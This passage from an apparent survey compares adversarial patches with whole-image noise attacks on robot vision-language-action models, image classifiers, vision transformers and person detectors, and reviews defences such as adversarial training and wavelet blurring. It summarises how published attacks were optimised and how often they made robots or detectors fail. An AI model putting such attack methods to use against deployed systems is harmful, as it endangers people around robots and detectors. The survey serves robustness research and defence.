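| Optimised noise, 4/255, four steps | 90.7% |
| Optimised noise, 4/255, six steps | 100% |
| Sparse noise, 4/255, four steps | 91.4% |
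| Sparse noise, 4/255, six steps | 100% |
| Visible patch (UADA) | 100% |

The drop at 2/255 may not be a threshold, because the search at that budget also had only two steps, and extra steps made a difference at 4/255. With more steps, the result at 2/255 might be higher than 39%.

Whole-image noise, sparse noise and the patch all reach 100%, so the experiment cannot rank them. The limits on how much each could change the image also differed widely. Noise of 4/255 can move a 224×224 image a straight-line distance of at most 6.1, and the sparse version about 1.9. A patch of 50×50 pixels, the usual size in this literature, can move it 86.6, though Zhang and colleagues do not state the size of theirs. The noise had a different advantage because the attack recomputed it for every frame, at about 0.06 seconds per step, while the patch took 15 hours to optimise and then stayed the same.

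The sparse noise stays within both kinds of limit, so an attacker who can freely rewrite the same squares in every frame could also succeed. This does not show that a person with a sticker could, because the squares need not touch and the noise in them keeps changing.

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, also tested both patches and whole-image changes on OpenVLA in LIBERO, using an attack suite called VLA-Fool. A patch on the robot's arm made every task fail, and a patch made to resemble a small object in the scene caused a 75.4% failure rate. Random noise over the whole image usually did less damage. The failure rate was 48.5% with Gaussian noise (standard deviation of 30 brightness levels out of 255) and between 50% and 54% with four other kinds of noise. The exception was salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white and caused an 84.9% failure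 rate.

These results don't show that patches are stronger than noise, because Yan and colleagues optimised the patches with full access to the model but drew the noise at random. ADVLA's optimised noise was less than a seventh the size of that Gaussian noise and stopped nearly every task. The absolute rates are also hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues ran each task five times, and their results table has no row for an unattacked robot. They ended each run after 200 steps, which is below LIBERO's usual limit for every task group, so some of the failures probably happened because the robot ran out of time.

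### One patch for many scenes and models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, made a patch for unseen scenes by shifting, skewing and rotating it at random over many frames, much as Brown and colleagues did with their toaster sticker. The patch covered 5% of the image. They developed it on OpenVLA, without querying the other models they tested it on. On a version of OpenVLA retrained for all four LIBERO task groups, the patch cut the success rate from 98.3% to 5.8%. On versions retrained for one group each, the rate fell from 97% to 43.5%. On π₀, which has a different architecture and training data, it fell only from 92% to 86%. The patch transferred well within the OpenVLA family but barely outside it, much like the forced-output images on vision-language models.

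The method includes a bounded whole-scene attacker that works against the patch. Before each update, it adds faint noise to the frame to weaken the patch's effect, then improves the patch against the noisy frame. This is adversarial training applied to the patch instead of the model. The benefit was small. In a harder test, the victim's success rate was 61.5% with this step and 62.3% without it.

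Many robot models reuse a public vision encoder, which gives the attacker another route. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) optimised patches using only the encoders' parameters and raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 25% to 100%. On two models that also have a wrist camera, failures rose from 3% to 65% (OpenVLA-OFT) and from 15% to 46% (π₀). Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch because they could not work out how one patch would look from both. Separate patches give the attacker more freedom than a single sticker on a table would.

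The optimised patches tended to look like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm, which appears in almost every training picture. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) supports this, finding that a UADA patch produced strong robot-like features inside the model at the patch's location. Such overfitting would help explain why one pattern works across so many tasks, since the arm is the one thing they all share.

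In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the encoder-only attack to world action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as the robot acts. They optimised the patch on six frames from a single task to maximise the average difference between the encoder's output with and without it. The patch covered about 6.5% of the input. It cut the success rate of one model, FastWAM, from 97.7% to zero across the 40 LIBERO tasks and from 90.9% to zero across 50 tasks on a second benchmark, RoboTwin. With random patches of the same size, the success rates were 81.5% and 79.2%. Without further optimisation, the patches reduced the success rates of three other model configurations to between 1% and 11%.

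The patch's effect depends largely on its position. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues moved the unchanged LIBERO patch to any other corner of the view, FastWAM's task success rate was at least 93.5%. A new patch optimised for any corner brought success back to zero. Success also fell sharply, from 65.6% to 3.9%, as the patch grew from 3.35% to 3.96% of the input. Patches built for vision-language-action models hardly worked on FastWAM, leaving success rates of about 76%.

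The same experiments show how a local patch can have the effect of a whole-scene attack. The patch changed only the pixels it covered, but 79% of the squared change in the encoder's output lay outside that area, compared with about 1% for a random patch. The encoder's attention layer, which mixes information between distant parts of the picture, spread the disturbance through the features that the robot acted on.

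### Attackers who see less

Wang and colleagues studied what an attacker can do after watching only the first frames of a task. They place a 42 × 42 pixel patch where the model's attention is strongest in the last observed frame, then optimise it to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the arm off its smooth path. OpenVLA failed 81.0% of its LIBERO tasks when the attacker had 30 frames, and 58.7% with 10 frames. The UADA attack, given the same frames and number of optimisation steps, caused failure rates of 58.9% and 23.6%. OpenVLA fails at about the latter rate with no attack, so UADA's usual failure rate of nearly 100% depends heavily on how much its attacker can see and compute.

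In the simulator, the patch appears as soon as the observed frames end, although optimising it takes around 50 seconds on a fast processor. A real robot would keep running during that time, so an attacker would more likely observe one run and disrupt a later one, when the scene might have changed.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, removed the need for access to the model's parameters. Their attack, DURA, starts from an ordinary picture and passes it through a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. At each step, DURA adjusts the picture to make the robot more likely to perform a chosen action, such as standing still. The result still looks natural. With the model's gradients, DURA stopped OpenVLA every time. With only the predicted actions, it caused an 86% failure rate, compared with 39.5% for the natural-looking picture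 before optimisation. This black-box version needs about 205,000 queries per patch, so the attacker must be able to query the model extensively.

### Pasted patches and printed ones

In nearly all of these tests, software pasted the patch into the image. This includes the patches that both Lu, Yu and colleagues and Han and colleagues call "physical", which were optimised on a model trained with footage of real robots and then pasted into the simulator. In both studies, these patches were weaker than the simulated ones. The OpenVLA version whose success rate fell to 5.8% under the simulated patch still succeeded 40.3% of the time under the "physical" one.

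The best evidence from a printed patch comes from Wang and colleagues, who mounted one 18 cm printed square on a rigid stand facing an overhead camera and ran two tasks 50 times each with and without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. Some of the drop may come from having a conspicuous new object in view. Wang and colleagues report no runs with a blank or random card, and in Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, a random patch alone raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 25% to 47%.

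Han and colleagues also printed their patch and tested it on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. They give no success rate. Lu, Yu and colleagues report a small test of three tasks on a real robot, in which every run with their patch failed.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues report larger numbers from a real robot arm. With 50 runs per condition, their attacks cut FastWAM's success rate from 92% to zero and a second model's from 80% to 20%. However, they describe the attacks as changes to the model's input images, so they may have added the patch digitally to the real camera's images.

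Newer work tries to make pasted patches behave more like printed ones. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) notes that pasted patches may not keep a consistent perspective across cameras, and attaches its patch to objects in the task instead. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) wraps the pattern around a ball placed in the workspace, so every camera sees part of the same object.

### Which attacker should a robot's owner worry about?

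Published success rates cannot show how noise and patches compare as threats, because few studies have measured both at comparable budgets and the near-perfect scores would hide any difference. The access each attack requires is more informative. ADVLA's noise requires someone to intercept every frame between the camera and the model and alter it before the robot acts. An attacker with that access might be able to send commands directly to the motors, and has little need for faint noise unless a person or a monitoring program is checking the images. The noise results are therefore better evidence of how fragile the encoder is than of what attacks to expect.

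An attacker can carry out a patch attack by placing a printed object in the robot's view, which people can do in a warehouse or a kitchen without touching the robot's software. For robots that work around strangers, this makes patches a more plausible threat than whole-scene attacks. Building the patch still takes some knowledge of the model or many queries to it, but if the model uses a public encoder, the attacker can get much of that knowledge from it.

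Failure rates are also a poor measure of harm under either threat model, because an arm that freezes and an arm that swings into someone both count as one failed task.

### Defences

Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder so that its features for a patched image match those of the clean one. The failure rate fell from 100% to 66% under their own attack and from 97% to 78% under UADA, while failures without any attack rose by less than two percentage points. The benefit was concentrated in the short tasks. In the group with the longest tasks, 91% still failed under their attack. Random patches became almost harmless, so the retraining seems to work better against the distraction a patch causes than against patches optimized to attack the model.

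Wang and colleagues tried JPEG compression and blurring against their patch, but both barely helped. Compression reduced the failure rate from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring reduced it to 80.2%. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* restricts its threat model to patches, and *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence against physical visual attacks.

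No published defence for these models appears to have been tested against both a patch and optimised whole-image noise. Compression and blurring would be easy to test against both. They tend to smooth away faint detail, so they might work better against noise of 4/255 than they did against a patch, but Zhang and colleagues tested no defences.

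## Stop signs and eyeglass frames: whole-image defences tested on patches

Since 2019, image classifiers have had the test that robot models lack, in which one defence is tested against both kinds of attacker. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested the two leading defences against small changes to the whole image on attacks that a person could wear or stick to a sign. They then built a defence against such attacks and, in an appendix, tested it on whole-image noise.

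One of the two defences was adversarial training on ℓ∞ noise. Some networks trained at a fixed ε of 4/255 or 8/255, while others followed a "curriculum" that began at 4/255 and doubled in stages up to 32/255. The other defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the image, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this 1,000 times and returns the most frequent label:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

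Here f is a classifier trained on noisy images and σ sets the strength of the noise. The noise tends to mask small adversarial changes, and the method comes with a proof that no change below a certain Euclidean (L2) size can alter the answer.

### The glasses and the stickers

Sharif and colleagues devised the eyeglass attack in 2016. The attacker wears frames printed with a pattern that makes a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. In Wu and colleagues' version, the system has to tell ten people apart, and the frames cover 6.5% of a 224×224 image. The attack tries five starting colours, keeps the best, and adjusts the pixels inside the frames for up to 300 gradient steps.

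The stop-sign attack, published by Eykholt and colleagues in 2018, uses several small rectangular stickers to make a classifier label the sign as something else, such as a speed limit. Wu and colleagues ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps on 40 stop-sign images, each 32×32 pixels.

Both attackers have white-box access and are patch-limited, but the region they can alter is shaped like a pair of glasses in one attack and scattered over a stop sign in the other. Wu and colleagues pasted the patterns into the images instead of printing them.

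### How the whole-image defences did

Adversarial training at 8/255 did best against the glasses, but it still recognised fewer than 40% of faces once the attack had enough steps. Its accuracy on untouched faces was below 70%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network. Smoothing recognised fewer than 20% of faces even against fairly weak attacks, and its accuracy often fell to nearly zero against strong ones.

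The stickers did less damage than the eyeglass frames. After 1,000 steps, the undefended network classified 25% of the 40 stop signs correctly, the best adversarially trained network 42.5%, and the best smoothed network 62.5%. The best adversarially trained network therefore got seven more signs right than the undefended one, and most of the other adversarially trained networks did about as well as no defence. The two defences ranked in the opposite order on the eyeglass frames, so neither is the better choice against patches in general.

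Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Noise over the whole image might be so hard to learn from that the trained networks never became robust to anything, or they might have become robust to the wrong attack. To find out, the team attacked the same kinds of network with the changes they had been trained to resist. On faces, a curriculum-trained network kept 73.6% accuracy under noise of 8/255, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. A smoothed network kept 83.0% under changes with a straight-line (L2) size of 3, against 3.2% without a defence. On traffic signs, the network that had scored 42.5% against stickers scored 86.8% under noise of 8/255, though this test used 16 kinds of sign rather than only stop signs.

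They concluded that the threat model was a mismatch for physical attacks. The evidence for this is good for adversarial training but weaker for smoothing on signs. The smoothed network scored 62.5% against stickers but only 23.5% under whole-image changes of straight-line (L2) size 2, so it was not obviously better against the kind of change it was built to resist.

The "mismatch" between the glasses and the noise combines two differences that the experiment cannot separate. The glasses change a different set of pixels, and they change those pixels far more. Frames covering 6.5% of the image can move it a straight-line distance of up to about 99, while noise of 8/255 can move it up to 12.2. A defence might fail against the glasses because of their shape, their strength or both.

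### Training on rectangles

The glasses and the stickers look nothing alike, but both cover part of the object. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a generic attack of this kind, the rectangular occlusion attack, in which the attacker chooses where to put one rectangle and what to draw in it. Ideally the attack would optimise a pattern at every possible position and keep the worst, but that takes too long to repeat throughout training. They split the problem in two:

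1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, moving five pixels at a time on faces and two on signs, and compute the classifier's loss at each position.
2. Keep the position where the loss was highest.
3. Fix the rectangle there and run projected gradient descent on the pixels inside it, letting each value move by up to half the brightness range.

The shortcut relies on the place where plain grey does the most harm also being a good place for an optimised pattern, which seems plausible but isn't guaranteed. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once, sums its squared values inside each candidate rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the positions with the highest sums, 30 for faces and 10 for signs.

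The defence is ordinary adversarial training with this attack as the inner step. The training rectangles covered about 10% of a face image and 5% of a sign image. On stickered stop signs, the best network scored 90.5% with the full search and 84% with the faster one. The first figure is probably slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues trained 16 variants and reported the best one on the same 40 signs. Even the worst variant scored 71%, which is better than smoothing. The best network's accuracy on all unattacked signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%.

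Rectangle training also worked far better against the glasses than either whole-image defence did, although glasses are not rectangular. It helped against triangles, circles and a heart covering 8% of the face.

### The same networks under both attacks

The appendices to Wu and colleagues' paper let readers compare one network of each type under both threat models. The patches are square and, like Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker, use one design for many images.

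| Accuracy | No defence | Trained on whole-image noise | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no attack | 98.9% | 90.6% | 98.7% |
| Faces, noise of 8/255 | 0% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Faces, 5% patch | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% |
| Faces, 20% patch | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
| Signs, no attack | 98.7% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Signs, noise of 8/255 | 24.7% | 86.8% | 46.9% |
| Signs, 5% patch | 75.9% | 86.9% | 90.3% |
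| Signs, 20% patch | 33.1% | 51.1% | 70.2% |

On faces, training against one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. The network trained on noise was more vulnerable to a 5% patch than an undefended network, and only slightly less vulnerable to a 20% patch. Training on rectangles did not help against noise. Even at 2/255, the rectangle-trained network scored 39.8%, compared with 44.0% for the undefended one.

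Wu and colleagues describe their defence as largely unhelpful against noise, which they expected because they designed it for an attacker who changes about 5% of the scene. That description fits the face results but understates the benefit for traffic signs, where rectangle training nearly doubled accuracy under noise. Training on noise also helped against patches on the traffic signs. The two tasks differ in image size, network and number of classes, so it is hard to say why training against one attack helped against the other only for traffic signs.

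Results on ImageNet, a larger dataset, were closer to those on stop signs. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks against whole-image noise of 4/255, then let an attacker change one 16×16-pixel square, about 0.5% of the picture. The noise training raised accuracy under this attack from 12.7% to 23.5% on one network and from 4.0% to 22.5% on the other, but when the attacker could change four squares, accuracy fell below 3% on both.

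### Stronger stickers and face masks

Wu and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on robustness to real stickers, because a printed attack is harder to carry out. This is reasonable for the attacks they ran, but a better-designed attack could do more damage. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) present one that places four small squares where each raises the loss most, then optimises their colours. Using about 5% of the pixels, it beat every other patch attack they tried on a network trained against rectangular occlusion, including the rectangular occlusion attack itself. The network's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 67.5%, and that of a second, smaller type of network fell to 45.3%. These stickers were also simulated, on synthetic images of seven kinds of sign.

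Shua and colleagues proposed changing the signs as well as the network. They searched for pictograms and colours that a classifier can tell apart more easily under attack, which raised accuracy from 67.5% to 83.9%. A separate set of designs raised accuracy under noise of 8/255 from 49.3% to 74.4%. People recognised the new signs nearly as well as the old ones (93% and 90% of the time, against 94%). But each set of signs and each network faced only one type of attack, and Shua and colleagues knew of no defence that covered both. Researchers have since tried combined training on person detectors.

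*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which two members of Wu's team co-wrote, retrained five face-recognition networks on rectangles and attacked them with a cloth face mask bearing a coarse grid of colours. The mask still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five. The network type from the 2019 experiments kept over 70% accuracy against glasses and stickers but was very vulnerable to the mask. On another network, FaceNet, the mask's success fell from 100% to 24%, while glasses and stickers remained much more effective. The claim that rectangle training generalises across shapes therefore holds for some networks and some shapes, and anyone using it would have to check their own network.

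Tong and colleagues also compared noise and patches on undefended networks that choose among 100 known people. With full knowledge of the network, every attack succeeded at least 94% of the time. The differences appeared when the attacker had less to work with:

- An attacker who knew neither the network's design nor its training data succeeded 40% to 87% of the time with noise of 8/255, but only 3% to 23% with glasses.
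- An attacker who had to use one pattern for 20 different faces succeeded 3% to 21% of the time with noise and 56% to 91% with a mask.

Noise therefore transferred better between networks, while the mask transferred better between people. But this depends on the task. When one of the networks had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, glasses designed without any knowledge of that network worked 79% of the time, compared with 26% for noise.

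### Uneven carry-over among whole-image attacks

Robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to another, even when the attacker controls the whole image. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of change. Three were limited in ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 size, one altered the image's JPEG encoding, and one warped the image as if it were printed on rubber. Training against strong warping improved accuracy under strong warping but reduced it under the other four attacks. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training was slightly less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks but more accurate against all the others, which suggests that ℓ∞, the field's most popular bound, was not the best one to train on.

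A follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), tested whether training against larger perturbations helps. It scored each network against each attack, with 100 meaning the network matched the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. As ε in ℓ∞ training rose from 4/255 to 32/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. The average score against six attacks not used in that training, which included adversarial fog and snow but no patches, fell from 42.3 to 31.8. An ordinary network scored 14.0, so ℓ∞ training did help against unfamiliar attacks, but past some point, raising ε reduced that benefit.

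*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also reports that networks each trained at one noise size, ε, degrade substantially when only the ε of the attack changes.

Given this, the failure against glasses seems less specific to patches. Adversarial training does give some protection against other attacks, but it is hard to predict how much.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

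The 2019 experiments used convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and combine neighbouring pixels first. The networks were old or small even then (the sign classifier had four layers). Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into squares and connect them all through attention. Early studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to whole-image noise, but they are often less robust to patches.

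*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size, trained with the same recipe. When corruption such as blur or random noise covered the whole image, the transformer DeiT-small misclassified 38.9% of images and the convolutional ResNet-50 misclassified 49.8%. When an attacker rewrote a single 16×16 square, the error rate was 61.5% for DeiT-small and 30.6% for ResNet-50. With two squares, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%.

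Gu and colleagues blame attention. A transformer can ignore a square that is merely damaged, but an optimised square can draw attention to itself and spread its influence to the rest of the picture. They tested this by flattening the attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ/T)

Zᵢⱼ measures how relevant square j is to square i, and αᵢⱼ is the resulting weight. Raising T above its usual value of 1 makes it harder for one square to dominate, and doing so made the transformers more robust to patches. Results from two other architectures support the explanation. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks, and so was Mixer, which also divides the image into squares but has no attention.

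Fu and colleagues varied extent and magnitude separately, again with DeiT-small and ResNet-50:

| Attack | Transformer accuracy | Convolutional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise, 0.001 per value | 53.7% | 35.0% |
| One square, any change | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| One square, at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One square, at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| 0.5% of pixels, all in one square | 7.9% | 24.0% |
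| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the number of altered pixels is the same in both. The convolutional network does better when those pixels are confined to one square, while the transformer does better when the attacker can scatter them. Patch strength also matters, since the transformer does better than the convolutional network against a faint patch but worse against a strong one.

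Gu and colleagues got a different result for faint patches. When changes were limited to 8/255, altering one square fooled their smaller transformer 11.2% of the time and the matching convolutional network 2.9% of the time. The disagreement may come from training, since Fu and colleagues used the networks' official releases, whose training recipes differ, whereas Gu and colleagues retrained the convolutional networks to match the transformers. Fu and colleagues also attacked the most sensitive squares.

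Training can matter this much. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), a patch attack left ResNet-50 with 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-small with 47.7%, while Gu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when it was trained with two standard methods of varying the pictures. One of these, CutMix, pastes a piece of one photograph over part of another, so the network trains on partly covered objects without an attacker.

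*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined ready-made patches with natural image noise and found attention-based networks more robust than convolutional ones, though not ready for real-world use. This is consistent with the earlier results against transformers, where attackers optimised each patch on the network they were attacking. Ready-made patches aren't optimised this way, so the choice between the two architectures may depend on whether the attacker can get access to the model.

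## Person detectors trained against patches and whole-image noise together

The networks in the eyeglass and stop-sign experiments were trained against one kind of attack, and on faces that training helped little against the other kind. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors against both at once. Detectors have a harder job than classifiers because a classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector has to find every object in it and return a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "person") and a confidence score.

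A returned box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object of that class well enough. The usual measure is

IoU = area shared by the two boxes / total area the two boxes cover

with a threshold of 0.5. The scoring then goes down the list from the most confident box. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the average of the precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect detector scores 100%. An attacker can lower it by hiding people or by making the detector report people who aren't there, so an AP of 60% doesn't mean that the detector found 60% of the people.

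### Clothes as very large patches

AdvPatch (Thys et al., 2019) is a printed square that a person holds in front of their body. Its side is a fifth of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, so it covers roughly a tenth of the box when the person is standing. Clothing attacks cover much more. AdvTexture (2022) repeats one pattern over a whole outfit, so part of the pattern is visible from every side. AdvCaT (2023) covers the outfit with a pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage.

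An outfit is still a patch in the sense that it leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, but it covers most of the object the detector has to find. Its wearer therefore controls more of the scene than a person with a sticker, but less than someone who controls all of it.

An adversarial pattern is much more effective when it covers more of the person. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, tested five published patterns, each both as a small patch and repeated over all of a simulated person's clothing. Against an undefended detector, full coverage raised the success rate of the AdvPatch pattern from 12.6% to 62.1% and that of the newer T-SEA pattern from 41.2% to 94.6%. The small AdvPatch did no better in this test than random, unoptimised camouflage, which succeeded 12.8% of the time.

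### How PBCAT trains a detector

PBCAT is adversarial training with two perturbations in each training picture, a strong one in small areas and a faint one everywhere:

1. For each labelled object, place a square inside its box half of the time. The centre is random, and the side is about 0.28 of the box's diagonal. If the square always sat in the same place, the detector could work out the box from the patch.
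2. Divide the square into 8 × 8 sub-patches.
3. Compute the gradient of the detector's loss at each pixel, average its size within each sub-patch, and keep the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages. These are the places where a change should do the most harm.
4. Change the pixels in those sub-patches, each by at most 64/255.
5. Add noise of at most 4/255 to every pixel in the picture.

The total change is

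δ = Apply(δₚ ⊙ M, x) + δ_g

where δₚ is the patch, M is a stencil with 1 in the sub-patches to keep and 0 elsewhere, and δ_g is the noise. Apply pastes the patch into the picture x. The 32 sub-patches have about the same total area as an AdvPatch square, but they are weaker, since a real patch can set a pixel to any value.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for the detector's own parameters and also the gradient g for the pixels. PBCAT uses the first to train the detector and the second to strengthen both perturbations:

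δ_g ← clip(δ_g + ε·sign(g), −ε, ε)

δₚ ← clip(δₚ + α·sign(g), −β, β)

PBCAT sets ε to 4/255, α to 8/255 and β to 64/255. It reuses each batch of images eight times, so the perturbations can build up without extra passes. It needs one pass however many objects an image contains, whereas Wu and colleagues' rectangle training would need a separate search for each object. Training took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for noise alone.

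### Which part of the training helped?

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on 80 kinds of everyday objects and then tested how well it found people. They pasted AdvPatch onto photographs and put the two clothing patterns on a rendered 3D figure. The attacks were adaptive, with each pattern optimised against the defended detector with full access to it. The table gives AP for the different kinds of training:

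| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Noise only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Noise and whole square patches | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Noise and a random half of the sub-patches | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Noise and the half with the largest gradients (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Against AdvTexture, PBCAT beat the best earlier defence, noise-only training, by 29.7 points. Noise-only training was designed for an attacker who makes faint changes to the whole image. Ten defences built for patches, most of which try to find the patch or suppress its effect inside the network, scored 6% or less against both clothing patterns. On ordinary photographs, PBCAT reduced AP only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%.

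Patch-only training did not help even against patches. This is surprising because rectangle training worked on classifiers, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) had a somewhat better result with another detector, YOLOv10, in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They trained it on patches, optimised new patches against the trained detector, and repeated the cycle up to five times. The trained detectors resisted the first generation of patches better than the original did, but later generations still worked, and the researchers concluded that this kind of training is not enough by itself.

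Adding noise to the patch training raised AP against AdvPatch from 35.4% to 72.8%. Against clothing, however, noise with whole square patches did worse than noise alone. Only the gradient-based choice of sub-patches brought AP against AdvTexture above 60%, to 60.2%. That result was sensitive to the training settings, as AP fell to 19.0% when training kept 70% of the sub-patches instead of half, and to 20.4% when each pixel was its own sub-patch. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they used for their reported results, so the 60.2% is probably somewhat optimistic. A second table gives 63.3% for what seems to be the same detector, so differences of a few points mean little.

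Noise-only training was also less reliable on other detectors. On FCOS, a single-stage detector, it raised AP against AdvTexture from zero to 30.1% but lowered AP against AdvPatch from 53.9% to 29.9%. On DN-DETR, a transformer, it helped against AdvPatch but not against adversarial clothing. PBCAT achieved higher AP than noise-only training against all three attacks on both detectors, though its AP ranged from 16.8% to 58.0%.

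### Larger patches in training

The direct way to prepare a detector for adversarial clothing would be to train it on patches as large as clothes. Li and colleagues tried larger squares, this time with 16 sub-patches:

| Side of the training square, as a share of the box's diagonal | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 78.3% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| 0.42 | 80.4% | 49.1% | 38.5% |
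| 0.57 | 63.4% | 24.6% | 43.6% |

Doubling the patch's side length, which quadruples its area, halved AP against AdvTexture and lowered it by 15 points against AdvPatch, but made little difference against AdvCaT. Li and colleagues guess that the network's capacity is too limited, and that a large patch with no cap on its strength destroys the information about the object that the detector needs to learn from.

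The second part of the guess is plausible, since the largest square is wider than a person's box when that box is twice as tall as it is wide. But they did not test it, for example with a larger network. If their usual cap of 64/255 also applied here, much of the person would have stayed visible under the patch, so something else must have contributed.

Under complete takeover, the loss of information is total. The attacker's part of adversarial training becomes

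max over all images x′ of L(f(x′), y)

and the original picture x has dropped out of it. Like the classifier that always gives the most common label, the detector can then do no better than return the same boxes for every picture. The patch-size experiment is much weaker evidence than this argument, because a larger network or a gradual increase in patch size might have coped with the larger squares. It does suggest that training can start to fail well before the attacker controls the whole scene. Someone who expects an attacker to replace the camera's images therefore can't solve the problem by training the detector on replaced images.

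### Noise that attackers can't use

Many researchers who study physical attacks consider whole-image noise irrelevant to such attacks. Li and colleagues call it impractical in the physical world, and Zhang, Chang and colleagues say that nobody can carry out such attacks there (*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, 2026). Bagley, Meakin and colleagues write that the early noise attacks had no real-world counterpart, but that the noise still worked after the altered pictures were printed and photographed again (*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, 2025). To use this, an attacker would need the camera to be pointed at the printout instead of the scene.

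A test against noise can be very misleading about how well a detector resists physical attacks. Zhang, Chang and colleagues retested the noise-trained Faster R-CNN and found that it kept an AP of 93% to 94% against two attacks that add faint noise. Against a T-shirt patch larger than AdvPatch, its AP was 9.6%, hardly better than the undefended detector's 8.9%.

PBCAT shows that noise can be useful in training even if no attacker will ever use it. Li and colleagues argue that, unlike large patches, faint noise exposes the detector to changes over the whole picture while leaving the objects recognisable. Zhang, Chang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that if faint patterns no longer work, the attacker has to use conspicuous ones. They measured the contrast in adversarial patterns at six scales, from fine to coarse. Patches optimised against a noise-trained detector had more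 contrast than ordinary parts of a photograph at every scale, whereas patches optimised against an undefended detector did not at the coarsest scale.

Their own defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense, makes use of this. It splits the picture into detail at several scales with a wavelet transform, blurs every region where the detail is unusually strong, and passes the result to the noise-trained detector. The table gives the lowest AP they found for each combination under adaptive attack:

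| Defence | AdvPatch | T-shirt patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Noise training | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Blurring | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Both | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Blurring and noise training together did far better against clothing than either alone, because noise training still helped when a patch evaded the wavelets. In one adaptive attack, the attacker kept every pixel of the patch close to mid-grey so that the wavelets would not detect it. This cut AP to 58.8% when blurring was the only defence, but AP was 92.7% with noise training as well.

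Zhang, Chang and colleagues also try to prove that the two defences leave no gap. They show that a change of at most ε per pixel produces detail of at most 2ⁱε at scale i, and conclude that any pattern too faint for the wavelets to detect must be a small change, which noise training covers. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the bound shows only that small changes produce faint detail. A large block of flat colour also has almost no detail inside it, but its pixels can differ greatly from the ones it replaces.

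The paper doesn't compare this defence with PBCAT. Its noise-only scores are within 1.5 points of Li and colleagues' on the three attacks both tested, so a rough comparison seems fair. Blurring with noise training scores about 10 points higher than PBCAT against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, and slightly lower against AdvCaT. The defence needs no retraining if a noise-trained detector is available, but takes 57 milliseconds per picture instead of 23.

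### Stronger clothes

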